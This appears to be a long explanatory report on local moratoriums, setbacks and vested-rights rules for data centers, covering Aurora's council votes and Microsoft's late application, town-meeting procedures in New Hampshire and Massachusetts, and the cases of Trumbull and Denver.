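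This is surprising because Coffman had cast the deciding vote in August. If all five supporters of Wiles's plan had backed the new proposal, his switch should have given it a simple majority. Either at least one of them did not back it, or the measure needed more than a simple majority, as emergency legislation often does.

### Vantage asks the city to wait

Vantage then asked Aurora to hold off on both a moratorium and new regulations while the company looked for another site, according to Harford (2026), in *Trident data center asks Aurora for pause on new regs, moratorium*. If Vantage hoped to stay in Aurora, it had reason to ask, because a moratorium would block the new application that another site would need, and any new setback would limit where it could look.

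Waiting had some appeal for a council member worried about a lawsuit, because if Vantage moved voluntarily, the neighbors would get what they wanted and the city wouldn't have to defend a refusal in court. But Vantage hadn't withdrawn its application. If the search failed, it could still try to build near Windler, and the city would have lost weeks it could have used to write stricter rules. One official, probably Coffman, rejected any delay and wanted regulations to ensure that "we never have another Trident situation again."

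On October 26, the council rejected a moratorium again, and residents shouted "shame." Gary Zimmerman, a resident, told the members, "We needed this moratorium and you all failed us," as neighbors cheered. Harford (2026) reported the exchange in *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'*.

Coffman tried again in November to pass a moratorium. Mark Freeman of Vantage said then that the company had not decided to relocate Trident, a more cautious position than its October request had suggested (Harford, 2026, *Aurora Mayor Coffman pursues data center moratorium amid calls for new regs*). The moratorium failed again on November 9, but a proposal to ban tax incentives for data centers advanced (Harford, 2026, *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances amid another failed push*).

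By November 18, another moratorium was heading for a vote, along with a rule on relocating Trident, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Another proposed Aurora data center moratorium and Trident relocation rule face vote* (2026). It made sense to consider the two together because a pause with no exception could have prevented Vantage from moving Trident elsewhere in Aurora, leaving the company with an application under way only at the disputed site in the city.

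The council adopted the moratorium on November 23.

| Date | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 10 | Wiles's indefinite pause | Rejected 6–5, with Coffman breaking the tie |
| August 10 | Gardner's plan for narrower rules | Approved 7–4 |
| Mid-September | Ban on evaporative cooling at future data centers | Approved; no agreement on setbacks |
| October 19 | Special meeting on an indefinite moratorium | Canceled by Coffman for lack of votes |
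| October 26 | Moratorium | Rejected |
| November 9 | Moratorium | Rejected |
| November 23 | Moratorium through September 2027 | Adopted |

### What changed the council's mind

The protests clearly helped persuade Coffman, but they don't explain why the council voted no on November 9 and yes on November 23. The neighbors had been just as insistent in October, when the council rejected a pause in front of them.

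The November 3 election doesn't explain it well either. Aurora elects its council in odd-numbered years, so no seats changed hands. Members might still have noticed voters elsewhere, such as those in Maine, approving limits on data centers, but they rejected the moratorium again six days later. The next city election may have mattered more. Coffman's seat is up in November 2027, and so are the seats of Bergan, Gardner, Hancock and Lawson, four of the five council members who opposed Wiles in August. But term limits may keep some of them from running again, and the election was already approaching when they voted no.

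Vantage's withdrawal fits the timing best, though its exact date is uncertain. Sentinel Colorado was still quoting Freeman's denial on November 18, but in the same words as on November 6, so the statement may have been out of date. The Denver Focal reported the withdrawal on November 24 in *Vantage Data Centers Abandons Trident Site in Aurora* (2026).

Coffman's remarks suggest that he knew earlier about Vantage's departure. After the November 23 vote, Harford quoted him as "grateful that the nightmare is over with and that you prevailed." A pause on new projects wouldn't have ended the neighbors' trouble with an application already under review, so he probably also meant Vantage's departure. Without Trident, the council could adopt a pause with much less fear of a lawsuit from the developer most likely to sue.

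Vantage may instead have left before the vote because it saw that a majority was forming. A pause with an end date also commits the city to less than the indefinite ones that Wiles and Coffman had sought, so the council may have found it easier to accept.

The neighbors' campaign probably did more to end the project than the moratorium did. Harford attributed the withdrawal to concerns about the nearby neighborhoods, while The Denver Focal cited pressure over energy use and transparency. Harford's explanation better fits the company's search for another site, since moving would put Trident farther from these homes but wouldn't reduce its electricity use.

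### What the pause covers

The pause stops new data center projects through September 2027. It reportedly applies to most of Aurora, so developers may still be able to apply in some areas. Microsoft's application, which entered city review hours before the vote, is going ahead.

Having left the Windler site, Vantage would have to wait until October 2027 to file for a new site in Aurora, unless the city made an exception or the company found land outside the area the pause covers. After the wait, it would face any rules the council had adopted in the meantime.

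Those rules could cover much more than cooling. Council members are expected to consider where data centers may go, how operators disclose and offset their energy and water use, and what they should provide the community, according to The Denver Focal's *Aurora City Council Weighs New Data Center Rules After Vantage Withdraws Plans* (2026). These topics include the public reporting that Wiles wanted in August. If the council takes the full ten months, it will vote on the rules shortly before the city election.

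### The 750-foot setback

The council returned to setbacks sooner than that. A proposal due before it on December 7 would bar data centers within 750 feet of residentially zoned land and make them a conditional use between 750 feet and half a mile away, according to The Denver Focal's *Aurora Council Weighs 750-Foot Buffer for Data Centers as Microsoft Project Looms* (2026).

The 750-foot limit alone might not have kept out a project like Trident. A square 108-acre site is about 2,170 feet on each side. If the land on one side were zoned for housing, a 750-foot strip would take up about a third of the site and leave about 70 acres. Two two-story buildings totaling 860,000 square feet would cover about 10 acres and fit easily in the rest. This assumes that the city measures the distance to the building. If it measures to the edge of the developer's property, any site next to a residential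 zone would be off limits, whatever its size.

The half-mile rule would reach much farther, to 2,640 feet, and so would cover that entire square site. A developer there would need the city council's approval, even in an industrial district where data centers don't need it now. Residents could then fight a particular project without first winning a moratorium.

The proposal measures distance from residential zoning rather than from houses, which would protect future residents of undeveloped land. This is useful in a growing area like northeast Aurora. However, the rule might not protect people who live in mixed-use districts unless the council counts those districts as residential.

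The pause already blocks most new applications, so the setback would have little immediate effect unless the council applied it to pending projects. It would mainly help the neighbors by remaining in force after September 2027. If the pause ended without a setback, another developer could apply to build on the site Vantage gave up, and much the same location rules would apply as before.

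## Hearings and town votes in Bow, New Hampshire and in Massachusetts

Aurora's city council rejected a moratorium on November 9 and adopted one two weeks later. Few New England towns could reverse a decision that quickly. In New Hampshire and Massachusetts towns, voters usually have to approve zoning rules, and officials must announce each vote well in advance. In Connecticut towns such as Cromwell, a commission writes the rules. *In New England, towns are using a very old approach* (Dario, 2026) described communities across the region using such local powers to slow or stop data centers.

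### From a draft to a town vote

A zoning change in New Hampshire usually begins with the planning board, which also reviews building projects. Its members draft the text, ask the town's lawyer to check it, and hold a public hearing where anyone may speak. If they change it substantially after the hearing, they must hold another at least 14 days later. The final version goes on the town ballot and normally needs a simple majority to pass.

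Most New Hampshire towns vote on the second Tuesday in March, but a town's select board, the small elected board that runs the town, can call a special town meeting sooner. Residents can also petition to put a zoning amendment on the March ballot with 25 signatures, even if the planning board opposes it. A petition suits a permanent ban better than a moratorium, because state law requires the planning board's recommendation and written findings for a moratorium.

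In Massachusetts, ten voters can propose a zoning change for a town's annual meeting. After the planning board holds a hearing, the proposal goes on the warrant, the list of items the town meeting may vote on. Many towns have an open town meeting, which any registered voter can attend, while some larger towns elect representatives to vote. In both kinds of town, a moratorium usually needs two-thirds of the votes, so a minority can block it. The town meeting can't consider a defeated proposal again for two years unless the planning board recommends it.

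The town clerk then sends the new by-law to the state attorney general, who has 90 days to reject it if it conflicts with state law or the constitution, but can't reject it merely for being unwise. The office has rejected some towns' pauses on battery storage because a state statute protects solar energy systems and related structures from unreasonable local rules. Data centers have no comparable protection, so the office should be more likely to approve a clearly temporary pause on them.

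In Massachusetts cities, zoning changes don't require a town meeting or this review. The city council adopts them, usually also by a two-thirds vote, after a planning board hearing. Councils meet all year; Northampton's discussed a moratorium in September and adopted one on November 5.

Developers can try to apply under the old rules in the weeks between a hearing and a town vote, but New Hampshire law mostly prevents this. In the 120 days before a town meeting, officials can't issue a building permit to someone who applied after the first notice of a zoning change that would forbid the building. Massachusetts law gives landowners more protection. An owner who files a subdivision plan before the town votes, and later wins approval for it, can generally keep the old zoning on that land for eight years, so a one-year pause would have little effect on a developer who had done this.

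### Nottingham's pause

Nottingham, a town of about 5,000 people in southeastern New Hampshire, called a special town meeting after the developer of a proposed data center had already withdrawn his application. Tom Moulton, a businessman, had proposed building it in a business park he owns on Route 4. Residents circulated a petition against the project, and so many planned to attend the start of the planning board's review on May 27 that the board moved the meeting to a school. Moulton withdrew the application that day. He told a reporter that he hadn't expected such a reaction at all (Gopalakrishnan, 2026).

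Residents filled the gym anyway and told the board they wanted no data center from anyone. NHPR's *As Nottingham continues to address backlash to data center proposal* (2026) reports that Kristen Lamb, an opponent, pointed out that Moulton or another developer could come back with a similar plan. A week later the board's chair, Drew Stevens, announced he had drafted a 12-month moratorium. Connecticut Public's *Nottingham residents say they don’t want a data center in town* (2026) quotes Stevens as saying the "all-volunteer board" needed to move quickly.

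The draft still had to go through the town's lawyer, a public hearing and the select board. In early July the planning board voted unanimously to send it to the voters, according to NHPR's *Nottingham’s 12-month moratorium on data center construction heads to a town vote* (2026). Voters approved it in September, about three months after Stevens announced the draft.

The vote was 1,335 to 143, or 90 percent in favor. It seems to have taken place on September 8, the day of the state's primary election, which would help explain why nearly 1,500 people voted on a zoning question. Denise and Jim Metcalf told Connecticut Public that they vote for opposite parties but agree about data centers. Granite Post's *Nottingham data center plan withdrawn* reports that the resident behind the petition was also proud that people had "come together despite political differences."

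Moulton's withdrawal probably widened the margin. Once nobody was offering the town tax revenue from a particular building, voters had little to lose by approving a pause. Bow's voters would face a harder choice, because the owner of the old power plant is warning them about what they might lose.

Stevens said in June that Nottingham's pause would give the board time to prohibit data centers through zoning. The ordinance describes the pause more neutrally, as time for the town to study the effects of data centers on land use, infrastructure and finances. A developer could cite that difference in court to argue that the study was a pretense.

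A subcommittee was to work on permanent rules through the summer, and the town plans to vote on them in March 2027. The pause should last until September 2027. If voters reject the rules in March, the town would need another special meeting to try again, because there is no regular election in the roughly six months that would remain and state law doesn't let the town simply repeat the pause.

In March 2026, voters in Canterbury, a small town north of Concord, changed the zoning code to ban data centers instead of adopting a moratorium. "I just don't think that they're coming here," a skeptic named Marcou had said before the vote, as Pereira (2026) reported in *Canterbury voters to consider forbidding data centers from coming to town*. New Hampshire then had ten data centers, the third fewest of any state. By the end of August, residents had learned of a plan for a very large data center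 in Bow, less than 20 miles south of Canterbury.

### The old coal plant in Bow

Bow, a town of about 8,000 people just south of Concord, is the site of Merrimack Station, New England's last coal-fired power plant, which stopped operating in 2025. The plant was once central to the town's finances, according to the Concord Monitor. Its owner, Granite Shore Power, now needs another use for the land.

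The site has much of what a data center developer would need. A Concord Monitor columnist noted that it covers 343 acres and has a rail line for bringing in heavy equipment, a 115-kilovolt grid connection, and the Merrimack River for cooling water. The power lines that used to carry electricity away from the plant could instead bring it in, but the utility would still have to determine whether the rest of the grid could supply the data center.

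Granite Shore Power asked Eversource, the utility that owns the lines, to study that question. The company's April federal filing concerns a 350 MW project but doesn't identify the type of project or its exact location, News From The States reported. The study is meant to find any "possible adverse impacts" on Eversource's system and the equipment needed to deal with them, according to WZID's *Granite Shore Power files request with Eversource for review of facility*. At full power, a 350 MW data center would use as much electricity as about 280,000 average American homes, roughly half the number of households in New Hampshire.

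The filing had been public for months before residents heard about it. On August 31, Don Kreis, who represents households in utility cases as the state's consumer advocate, wrote on X that an Eversource representative had "let slip" talks with a developer. Kreis and the Concord Monitor column *Rates and Rights* (2026), whose headline urged readers not to panic, both gave the size as up to 200 MW. The larger figure may leave room for growth, or the plans may have changed since April. A town official later confirmed to the Concord Monitor that a company had held high-level discussions about bringing a data center to Bow.

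By September 2, state lawmakers and local officials were calling for a moratorium (Davis, 2026, *Politicians Pile On Calls for Moratorium as Data Centers Talks In Bow*). Governor Kelly Ayotte, a Republican running for re-election, opposed the Bow project and said she would propose a multi-year statewide moratorium in her next budget (Dario, 2026, *Governor Ayotte proposes data center moratorium*). In May, she had argued that data centers could make energy costs "skyrocket" and that communities should have a say.

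The legislature would have to agree, and earlier in the year it had shown little interest in restricting data centers. When Democrats proposed state regulation of data center construction, Republicans amended the bill to limit towns' oversight instead, and it failed. Another bill, in the House, would have prohibited them, but it died in committee. State Senator Debra Altschiller said this left towns with whatever rules they already had, "and it's not a whole lot."

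New Hampshire's next budget period begins in July 2027, so Bow might want its own pause until then even if the legislature adopted Ayotte's proposal.

### What Bow heard on December 3

In late September, residents protested against converting the plant, as a photograph in *As Bow considers data center moratorium, what we know (and don't)* (Dario, 2026) shows. On September 22, Beth Hamilton-Karas came to a meeting in Bow from Pembroke, the town across the river. She lives just over a mile from the plant, closer than most people in Bow, according to *'Please, do not allow this to happen'* (Gopalakrishnan, 2026). Pembroke residents can speak at Bow's hearings but can't vote in its elections. Bow would collect the property taxes, although some of the plant's nearest neighbors live in another town.

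WZID's *Bow Planning Board to hold public hearing on moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) reported that more than 800 residents signed a petition for a one-year pause on data center development. That is about one in ten people in Bow, including children. The signers were worried about electricity costs, water, noise and the environment. Gopalakrishnan (2026) wrote in *Bow holds public hearing over data center development pause* that the planning board scheduled a hearing for December 3 on whether the pause should go on the town warrant.

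About a dozen people stood outside the high school that evening with signs denouncing artificial intelligence. Some opponents want Granite Shore Power to redevelop the site but had expected the solar panels and batteries it planned earlier. Wisniewski described a sign held by Heather Johnston that read, "What happened to the renewable energy park?!?" The Concord Monitor columnist blamed the Trump administration's hostility to renewable energy for the loss of the earlier plan.

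Most people at the hearing opposed a data center, but about six residents said the town should consider one for the jobs and tax relief, according to WZID. Bow's property tax is about $20 per $1,000 of assessed value, or $10,000 a year on a $500,000 house. One resident told the Concord Monitor that it "would be great" if a data center could keep taxes stable for a few years. Granite Shore Power has warned that a moratorium could deprive the town of future tax revenue, jobs and the chance to redevelop the plant.

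In accounts of the Bow dispute, residents and the landowner argue for the jobs, as a representative of construction unions did in Pittsburg, California. People who want New Hampshire to grow disagree about that argument. Taylor Caswell, long the state's top business development official, said in NH Business Review's *Powering AI* that a data center employs relatively few people and that a factory would be a better use of the land and power. Jeremy Hitchcock, who founded the internet company Dyn in New Hampshire, argued for building in the region, saying that computing companies want facilities close to the people who use them.

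A one-year pause may delay Granite Shore Power by less than a year. Before a large data center could run at full power, Eversource would have to study the grid and might have to build new equipment, and some of that work could go on during the pause. The greater risk for Granite Shore Power is that a prospective tenant will choose a site in another town where it can apply immediately.

The draft would pause all "Large, Resource Consuming" developments, not only data centers. This makes it harder for a developer to avoid the pause by calling its building something else, as critics accuse Google of doing in San Jose. But it might also cover a factory that residents would welcome on the site. Officials plan to refine the draft, and a threshold for power or water use would clarify which projects it covers.

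The board will hold a second hearing on January 7 and then decide whether to put the moratorium before voters on March 9. If it makes another substantial change that night, it will need a third hearing, no earlier than January 21. The final text must reach the town clerk by February 2, so there is time for one more round of changes but probably not two.

A pause that took effect on March 9 would expire a few days before the town's next regular vote, on March 14, 2028. The gap need not matter if the planning board had already given notice of permanent rules, because the state's 120-day provision should then stop new applicants from getting permits in the meantime. Bow would still have less than a year to write those rules, since the board would have to finish its hearings by early February.

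### What Massachusetts communities are weighing

Massachusetts cities and towns have proposed several kinds of restriction. Most of those in the table acted without a large project pending.

| Place | Proposal | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton (town) | Moratorium | Kraft Group's 900 MW campus | Under consideration |
| Lowell (city) | 360-day moratorium, with a possible 180-day extension | Complaints about the Markley data center | Adopted in early 2026 |
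| Mansfield (town) | 2 MW limit | Precaution; no project pending | Reported as approved in May |
| Wilmington (town) | Moratorium, later a 2 MW limit | Precaution; Lowell's example | Hearing on the limit set for September 29 |
| Athol (town) | Moratorium | Need for rules | Draft sent to the town's lawyer in August |
| Holyoke (city) | Ban on AI data centers | 20 MW riverside proposal | Adopted June 16 |
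| Shutesbury (town) | Ban | Regional concern | Adopted by November |
| Greenfield, Easthampton and Westfield (cities) | Moratoriums | Regional concern; a large campus planned in Westfield | Adopted by November |
| Northampton (city) | One-year moratorium | Regional concern | Adopted November 5 |
| South Hadley (town) | Moratorium or ban | Governor's order of September 8 | Stalled in October |
| Amherst (town with a council) | Ban or moratorium | Regional concern | Talks resume January 6 |

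### The $16 billion proposal in Sutton

Sutton, a town of about 9,000 people south of Worcester, has by far the largest project in the table. Sunil (2026), in *Massachusetts town residents push back against Kraft’s proposed $16 billion data center*, gives its capacity as 900 MW. At full power, it would use as much electricity as about 720,000 average American homes. The $16 billion price is nearly $18 million per megawatt, well above the roughly $10 million that a data center often costs without its computers, so it may include some computers or new power equipment.

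Town officials said in November that they were giving the project "good-faith consideration," according to CBS News' *Mega data center proposed by Kraft Group getting "good-faith consideration"*. Residents already opposed the project by then. CBS News reported that hundreds of people signed a petition to stop it and that the town began to consider a moratorium.

Those officials can negotiate with the Kraft Group, but they can't adopt a zoning moratorium on their own. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Sutton Home Rule Charter* (2015), a bill setting out the town's form of government, gives legislative power to a town meeting open to all voters and executive power to a board of selectmen. In Massachusetts, 200 registered voters can require the selectmen to call a special town meeting. Hundreds of signatures could be enough, but only if registered Sutton voters signed a formal written request.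 The planning board would still have to hold a hearing before a vote on a zoning article.

The two-thirds rule could help either side. If current zoning allows the campus, opponents need two-thirds of a town meeting to pause it. If the Kraft Group needs a zoning change, the company needs two-thirds, and opponents can block the change with just over a third. The company might also be able to protect the land from a moratorium for years by filing a subdivision plan before any vote. Residents who want a pause therefore have a reason to seek an early meeting, even though more time might help them win over undecided neighbors.

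### Lowell's pause and the 2 MW limits

Lowell, a city north of Boston, adopted the first data center moratorium in Massachusetts. It already had the Markley Group's 14-acre data center. *Is Your Community Ready for a Data Center?*, a Sierra Club article (Lambert, 2026), calls that data center a source of pain for the surrounding neighborhood. The city paused new data centers and expansions for 360 days. Officials can extend the pause by 180 days, according to BINJ's *Can Massachusetts Avoid Data Center Distress Seen In Other States?*, so it could last until the middle of 2027.

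Neighbors have also gone to court over a planned 352,000-square-foot expansion and its state air permits, according to Hoodline's *Mansfield pulls plug on mega data centers* (2026). The data center already operates next to them, while people in most of the other communities in the table are worried about one that might be built.

In June, the economic development committee in nearby Wilmington voted 6–0, with two abstentions, to ask for a special town meeting on a moratorium. Committee member Mark Gauthier suggested copying Lowell's text and replacing "the city of Lowell" with "the Town of Wilmington," as quoted in Wilmington Apple's *Wilmington Economic Development Committee Endorses Moratorium On Data Centers* (2026). Lowell's council could adopt the measure itself, but Wilmington needs a town meeting and the attorney general's approval.

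By September, Wilmington was considering a permanent by-law to block any data center above 2 MW, according to *Wilmington MA Proposes Ban on Large Data Centers* (Chen, 2026). Mansfield had chosen the same limit in the spring, when it had no proposals to review. Its planners wanted to prevent a developer from building a huge data center under the rules for an ordinary warehouse.

A 2 MW data center uses about as much power as 1,600 homes. It can run the computers of a hospital or a sizable company, and one or two large generators could supply its backup power. Sutton's data center would be 450 times as big. The limit therefore effectively bans hyperscale data centers while still letting local employers run their own computers.

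A special permit requirement would be less restrictive, because a town could still approve a larger project it liked. Under Massachusetts law, a five-member board needs four votes to grant such a permit, so opponents would have to persuade only two members, but they would have to do it for every project.

### Western Massachusetts

Holyoke was the first city in Massachusetts to ban AI data centers. Residents had spent weeks opposing a proposed 20 MW data center on the bank of the Connecticut River, and they packed the council chamber on June 16 and cheered as the council passed the citywide ban, according to Gelinas (2026), in *Holyoke first in state to ban development of AI data centers*. The project was small compared with those in Sutton and Bow, but it was ten times Mansfield's limit.

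Several universities opened a computing center in Holyoke in 2012, partly to use the city's hydroelectric power. Whether a ban on "AI" data centers applies to a building depends on what runs inside, which a city can't easily check, and universities use AI too. Wilmington and Mansfield avoid this problem by measuring power.

Servistar Realties has planned a much bigger project in Westfield, a campus that would cost about $2.7 billion and be the first hyperscale AI data center in Massachusetts. In November 2024, the state introduced a sales tax exemption of up to 20 years to attract more such projects. Westfield later adopted a moratorium on data centers as well.

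The pauses spread quickly among the region's other cities in the fall. Easthampton's planning board unanimously supported a draft on September 15, according to Ferland (2026), in *Easthamtpon moves to pause data centers*, and the city had a moratorium by early November. Feyre (2026) reported in *Northampton City Council considers data center moratorium* that Northampton's council agreed on how to proceed in early September. In October the council voted to form a committee to study the local effects of data centers, which could also help the city defend a pause in court. The planning board and a council committee then both recommended a pause on commercial data centers without a dissenting vote, according to Cammalleri (2026), in *Northampton data center moratorium*.

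The small town of Shutesbury was due to vote on a moratorium on May 9 and had a ban by November. Athol, east of the Connecticut River valley, has moved more slowly. Its planning board voted unanimously in August to send a draft moratorium to the town's lawyer, according to the Athol Daily News' *Athol Planning Board advances data center moratorium* (2026). Amherst calls itself a town but has an elected council instead of a town meeting, so it can decide on a ban or a moratorium without a vote of residents.

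South Hadley is an exception to the general rush. It began drafting a moratorium or ban after Governor Maura Healey signed an executive order on September 8 that, among other things, required local approval. By late October the effort had stalled while officials considered the effects on utilities and economic development, according to *South Hadley holds off on data center moratorium as officials weigh effects* (Klein, 2026). The town owns its electric utility, so officials have a direct financial reason to study data centers before deciding whether to exclude them. A large customer could help pay the utility's fixed costs, but it could also force the town to buy more power and equipment.

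Klein reported that by December 4 the state Legislature was also drafting rules. A state law could set minimum standards for noise, water or power in every community. It could also limit what communities may forbid, as Republicans in New Hampshire's legislature had tried to do.

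## Projects that a pause does not stop

The votes in New England towns, like those in Aurora and the Bay Area, mostly affected future applications. A developer who has already filed plans, received a permit or begun construction can often continue under the old rules. Because of these vested rights, a data center that residents were worried about can still be built after they win a moratorium.

### When the protection begins

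States start the protection at different points, depending on how they divide the risk of a rule change between developers and towns.

In Connecticut and Colorado, a project's protection from a later pause starts when the developer files an application. Anyone can check the filing date, and a developer who has paid for designs doesn't lose that money because a council changed its mind during the review. But an application costs little compared with a data center, so a developer can secure the old rules for a huge project before any official has considered it. There may also be few old rules to apply. Denver7 reported in May that 71 percent of Colorado cities had no regulations specific to data centers, according to figures from Denver's government.

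In Massachusetts, a project is usually protected from a new zoning rule only if officials issued its building permit or special permit before the first published notice of a hearing on that rule. The owner then generally has to start work within a year. A subdivision plan can also protect a project by freezing the site's zoning for years.

In California, a project is generally protected from a pause only if the developer has a building permit and has done substantial work, or taken on substantial debts, in reliance on it. In *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), the state's supreme court ruled against a company that had spent more than $2 million preparing land for housing but had no permit for the buildings. The court didn't want a government to lose its power to protect the public because someone had made expensive plans. Developers can get protection earlier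 by negotiating a development agreement, a contract in which the city promises not to change the rules for their project.

The Pittsburg council paused only the later phases of AVAIO's project. Under the California rule, it may have been legally able to halt the first phase too, unless AVAIO had a development agreement, or a building permit and substantial work under way.

### Colorado's and Connecticut's statutes

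| | Colorado (C.R.S. §§ 24-68-101 to -106) | Connecticut (C.G.S. §§ 8-2h and 8-3) |
|---|---|---|
| Which rules apply | Those in force when the developer submitted a substantially complete application | The zoning in force at filing, if the application complied with it |
| Exception for pending applications | New rules necessary for the immediate preservation of public health and safety | None in the text |
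| Protection after approval | Three years, or longer by agreement | Generally at least five years to finish the work |

When a project needs approval in several stages, Colorado applies the rules in effect on the date of the first application, so a developer can be protected before filing detailed building plans. In both states, some new rules, such as building and fire codes, can still apply.

The health and safety exception is the most important difference because it lets a Colorado council argue that a new rule is urgent enough to cover a pending project. Aurora would have trouble making that argument after rejecting a moratorium three times, because a developer could ask what had become urgent since the last rejection.

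Colorado also lets a city cancel an approved plan if it compensates the developer for costs since the approval, such as site preparation and consultants' fees, but not for any fall in the land's value. A city that cancels soon after approval might therefore pay much less than the sums developers mention in lawsuits, though the amount would rise as work continued.

### Microsoft's application in Aurora

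Microsoft wants to build a data center near East 56th Avenue and the E-470 toll road, about a mile north of the site Vantage abandoned. CBS Colorado found the application in city records and reported it on November 29, according to Voltgrid News' *Microsoft Aurora Data Center* (2026). Microsoft applied in October and revised the application on November 20. A city letter gave November 23 as the start of the review, and the council adopted its moratorium that night.

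Microsoft bought about 260 acres near Denver's airport in March 2022, according to CoStar News' *Microsoft's Big Denver Land Deal Is Latest Sign of Tech Industry Push* (2022). Baxtel places that land just south of a logistics park at 60th Avenue and E-470, so it is probably the site of the proposed data center. In October, Microsoft also filed a subdivision plat, a map dividing land into lots.

Reports of the project's size differ widely. CBS Colorado gave about 385,000 square feet, while The Denver Focal reported 1.5 million on December 7, citing plans submitted to the city. The smaller figure may describe one building and the larger one the whole site, since four buildings of 385,000 square feet would total 1.54 million. The land would have room for four, as each would cover less than nine acres even on a single floor.

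The larger figure, 1.5 million square feet, could also be a mix-up with Trident. According to Voltgrid News, The Denver Gazette took the same figure from Vantage's filings for Trident. Baxtel's directory lists Trident at 860,000 square feet, so its size is uncertain too. Press reports through December 7 don't settle which figure is right for Microsoft.

The difference in size matters for the neighbors and the grid. Microsoft's expected power use hasn't appeared in these reports, but at the same power per square foot as the first phase of the Pittsburg project, 385,000 square feet would need about 110 MW and 1.5 million square feet about 430 MW.

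#### Which rules apply

The pause doesn't affect data centers whose applications the city had already accepted. By November 29 the city hadn't said whether Microsoft's was one of them, but two days later Harford reported that the company was moving forward. State law also favors Microsoft, because a court could treat the October submission, the November revision or the start of the review as the filing date, and all three came before the vote. The city could best argue that the application still wasn't substantially complete, but the late revision supports that argument only slightly.

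It is also unclear whether the pause covers the site. The council barred new data centers "west and south" of the intersection of Powhaton Road and Interstate 70. Microsoft's site is west of Powhaton Road but north of the interstate. The pause reportedly applies to most of the city, so it probably covers any land that is either west of the road or south of the interstate, including this site. That would leave only the city's far northeast open to new applications.

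Microsoft should have to follow the ban on evaporative cooling, which Sentinel Colorado reported in mid-September, if the ban had taken effect by the filing date. The 750-foot setback the council was due to consider on December 7 would come too late unless the council invoked the health and safety exception. The council would need evidence of a specific danger to do that, and data on noise or generator exhaust would help more than a general preference for distance.

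The city can still require the project to meet its existing standards, including those for drainage, roads, landscaping and fire safety. If the site is in a mixed-use district where data centers are a conditional use, the council also votes on the project.

Councilmember Amy Wiles told The Denver Focal that "it feels like history is repeating itself," and she hopes to persuade Microsoft to move farther from homes. Microsoft might be able to do that on its current land. If the 260 acres were a square with housing on one side, a 750-foot setback would still leave about 200 acres to build on. Gary Zimmerman, who had also opposed Trident, would probably want a larger move, since he said the whole area was zoned residential and the data center belonged "further out."

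Members of Join Unite, the neighbors' group, learned of Microsoft's plans days after celebrating the moratorium. "It took the stress off us," Dan Bergander said of the vote in Focal News' *Microsoft Data Center Application Slips In Hours Before Aurora's Moratorium Vote* (2026). Bergander now wants a short, plain summary of the site plan, including whether this is the first of several buildings. Microsoft told CBS Colorado it would respond but hadn't by publication, and it didn't respond to The Denver Focal either.

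Another member, Tara Miller, wants the state to regulate data centers because she thinks the city-by-city "patchwork approach" isn't working. According to The Colorado Sun (2026), state legislators let two competing bills die in 2026, so statewide rules couldn't come before the 2027 session.

### An old data center in Trumbull

A developer may not need a new application if the building is already a data center. In Trumbull, Connecticut, the two-year moratorium took effect when the town council adopted it, but it may not stop the AI conversion that Pennello described. The site is apparently the former Nasdaq data center in Trumbull Corporate Park, where workers had begun demolishing one of three buildings, according to *Trumbull Town Council Oks moratorium on new data centers* (Larkin, 2026). Larkin called the moratorium a "tepid step" and reported that many residents at the hearing wanted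 more.

The most likely legal explanation is the protection for nonconforming uses, which were lawful when they began but which newer rules would forbid. Connecticut towns can't use zoning to end such a use unless the owner voluntarily gives it up and intends not to resume it. Under the statute, demolition alone doesn't prove that intent, so an owner can tear down part of an old data center without automatically losing the right to run one there.

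It is harder to say whether an AI data center is still the same use. Connecticut's supreme court held in *Zachs v. Zoning Board of Appeals* (1991), a case about a telecommunications tower, that doing more business isn't by itself an illegal expansion. Courts compare the nature and purpose of the old and new uses, and their effects on the neighborhood.

The owner in Trumbull could argue that the building would store and process data, as it always had. Neighbors could answer that AI chips draw far more power than ordinary servers, so the site might need new transformers, cooling equipment and generators. The neighbors' argument would be stronger if the owner replaced the demolished building with a larger one.

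The town could have covered the conversion of existing buildings in its moratorium, as New Haven's proposal does. That might slow a project that needs new permits, but the owner could still claim a right to continue the old use. An owner might also challenge the moratorium because it came from the town council rather than a zoning commission.

### One building spared in Denver, two blocked

Denver's city council unanimously adopted a one-year moratorium on May 18, 2026, that stopped the city from accepting or processing new zoning permits and site development plans for data centers. The moratorium didn't stop the building CoreSite was putting up in Elyria-Swansea, but it blocked two more the company had planned there, according to *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers* (Bhakta, 2026).

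City leaders said they spared the first building because CoreSite already had its approvals and construction was so far along that the city expected it to be finished that summer. Such a project would probably have had a vested right even under California's strict rule.

The first building has about 180,000 square feet (Plautz, 2026, *The data center debate comes to Denver*), and the complete campus would have 590,000 (Pagosa Daily Post, *How to View Denver’s Proposed Moratorium on Data Centers*). The pause therefore spared about 30 percent of the planned space and blocked the rest. The Colorado Sun put the whole campus at 65 to 75 MW. If power use is proportional to floor area, the first building would use 20 to 23 MW and the blocked buildings 45 to 52 MW.

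The neighbors had spent about a year fighting the first building. After more than two hours of testimony, Council President Amanda Sandoval apologized to them and called the city's decision to allow the building "a misstep." One activist, Alessandra Chavira, still hopes it will be shut down and used for something else. The city could regulate its noise or other effects, but closing a lawful new building would be legally difficult and probably expensive.

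A CoreSite spokesperson said the moratorium was "not about CoreSite" but about future development. This was true of the building under construction, but the rules that follow the moratorium could determine whether the company can build the rest of its campus.

Those rules may not be ready when the pause ends on May 21, 2027. Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom* (2026) reported that a working group would make recommendations by May and the council would take up a package of policies in the summer. Unless the council extends the pause or moves faster, developers will have weeks or months to file under the old rules. CoreSite could submit applications for its next two buildings then, and Colorado's statute would generally protect a complete application from rules adopted later.

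Denver's first moratorium went from a council committee to taking effect in about seven weeks. An extension on the same schedule would have to reach the committee by the end of March 2027, before the working group is due to finish.

### Does announcing a pause start a rush?

A developer who expects stricter rules has a reason to file early, especially in a state where filing an application is enough to keep a project under the existing rules. There is less direct evidence that developers do this than the arguments over moratoriums might suggest.

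Aurora's council publicly debated a pause for 15 weeks before adopting one. Microsoft filed its application during that time and submitted its revision after news reports that another vote was coming. The debate may have made Microsoft file sooner, but it probably didn't create the project. Microsoft had probably owned the land for more than four years, and plans for a building of that size usually take months to prepare. Review cycles also often begin on Mondays, so the start date alone is weak evidence that Microsoft was rushing to beat the pause.

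If Aurora's council had adopted Wiles's proposal in August, the city would have had grounds to turn Microsoft away in October, whatever the company's motive was.

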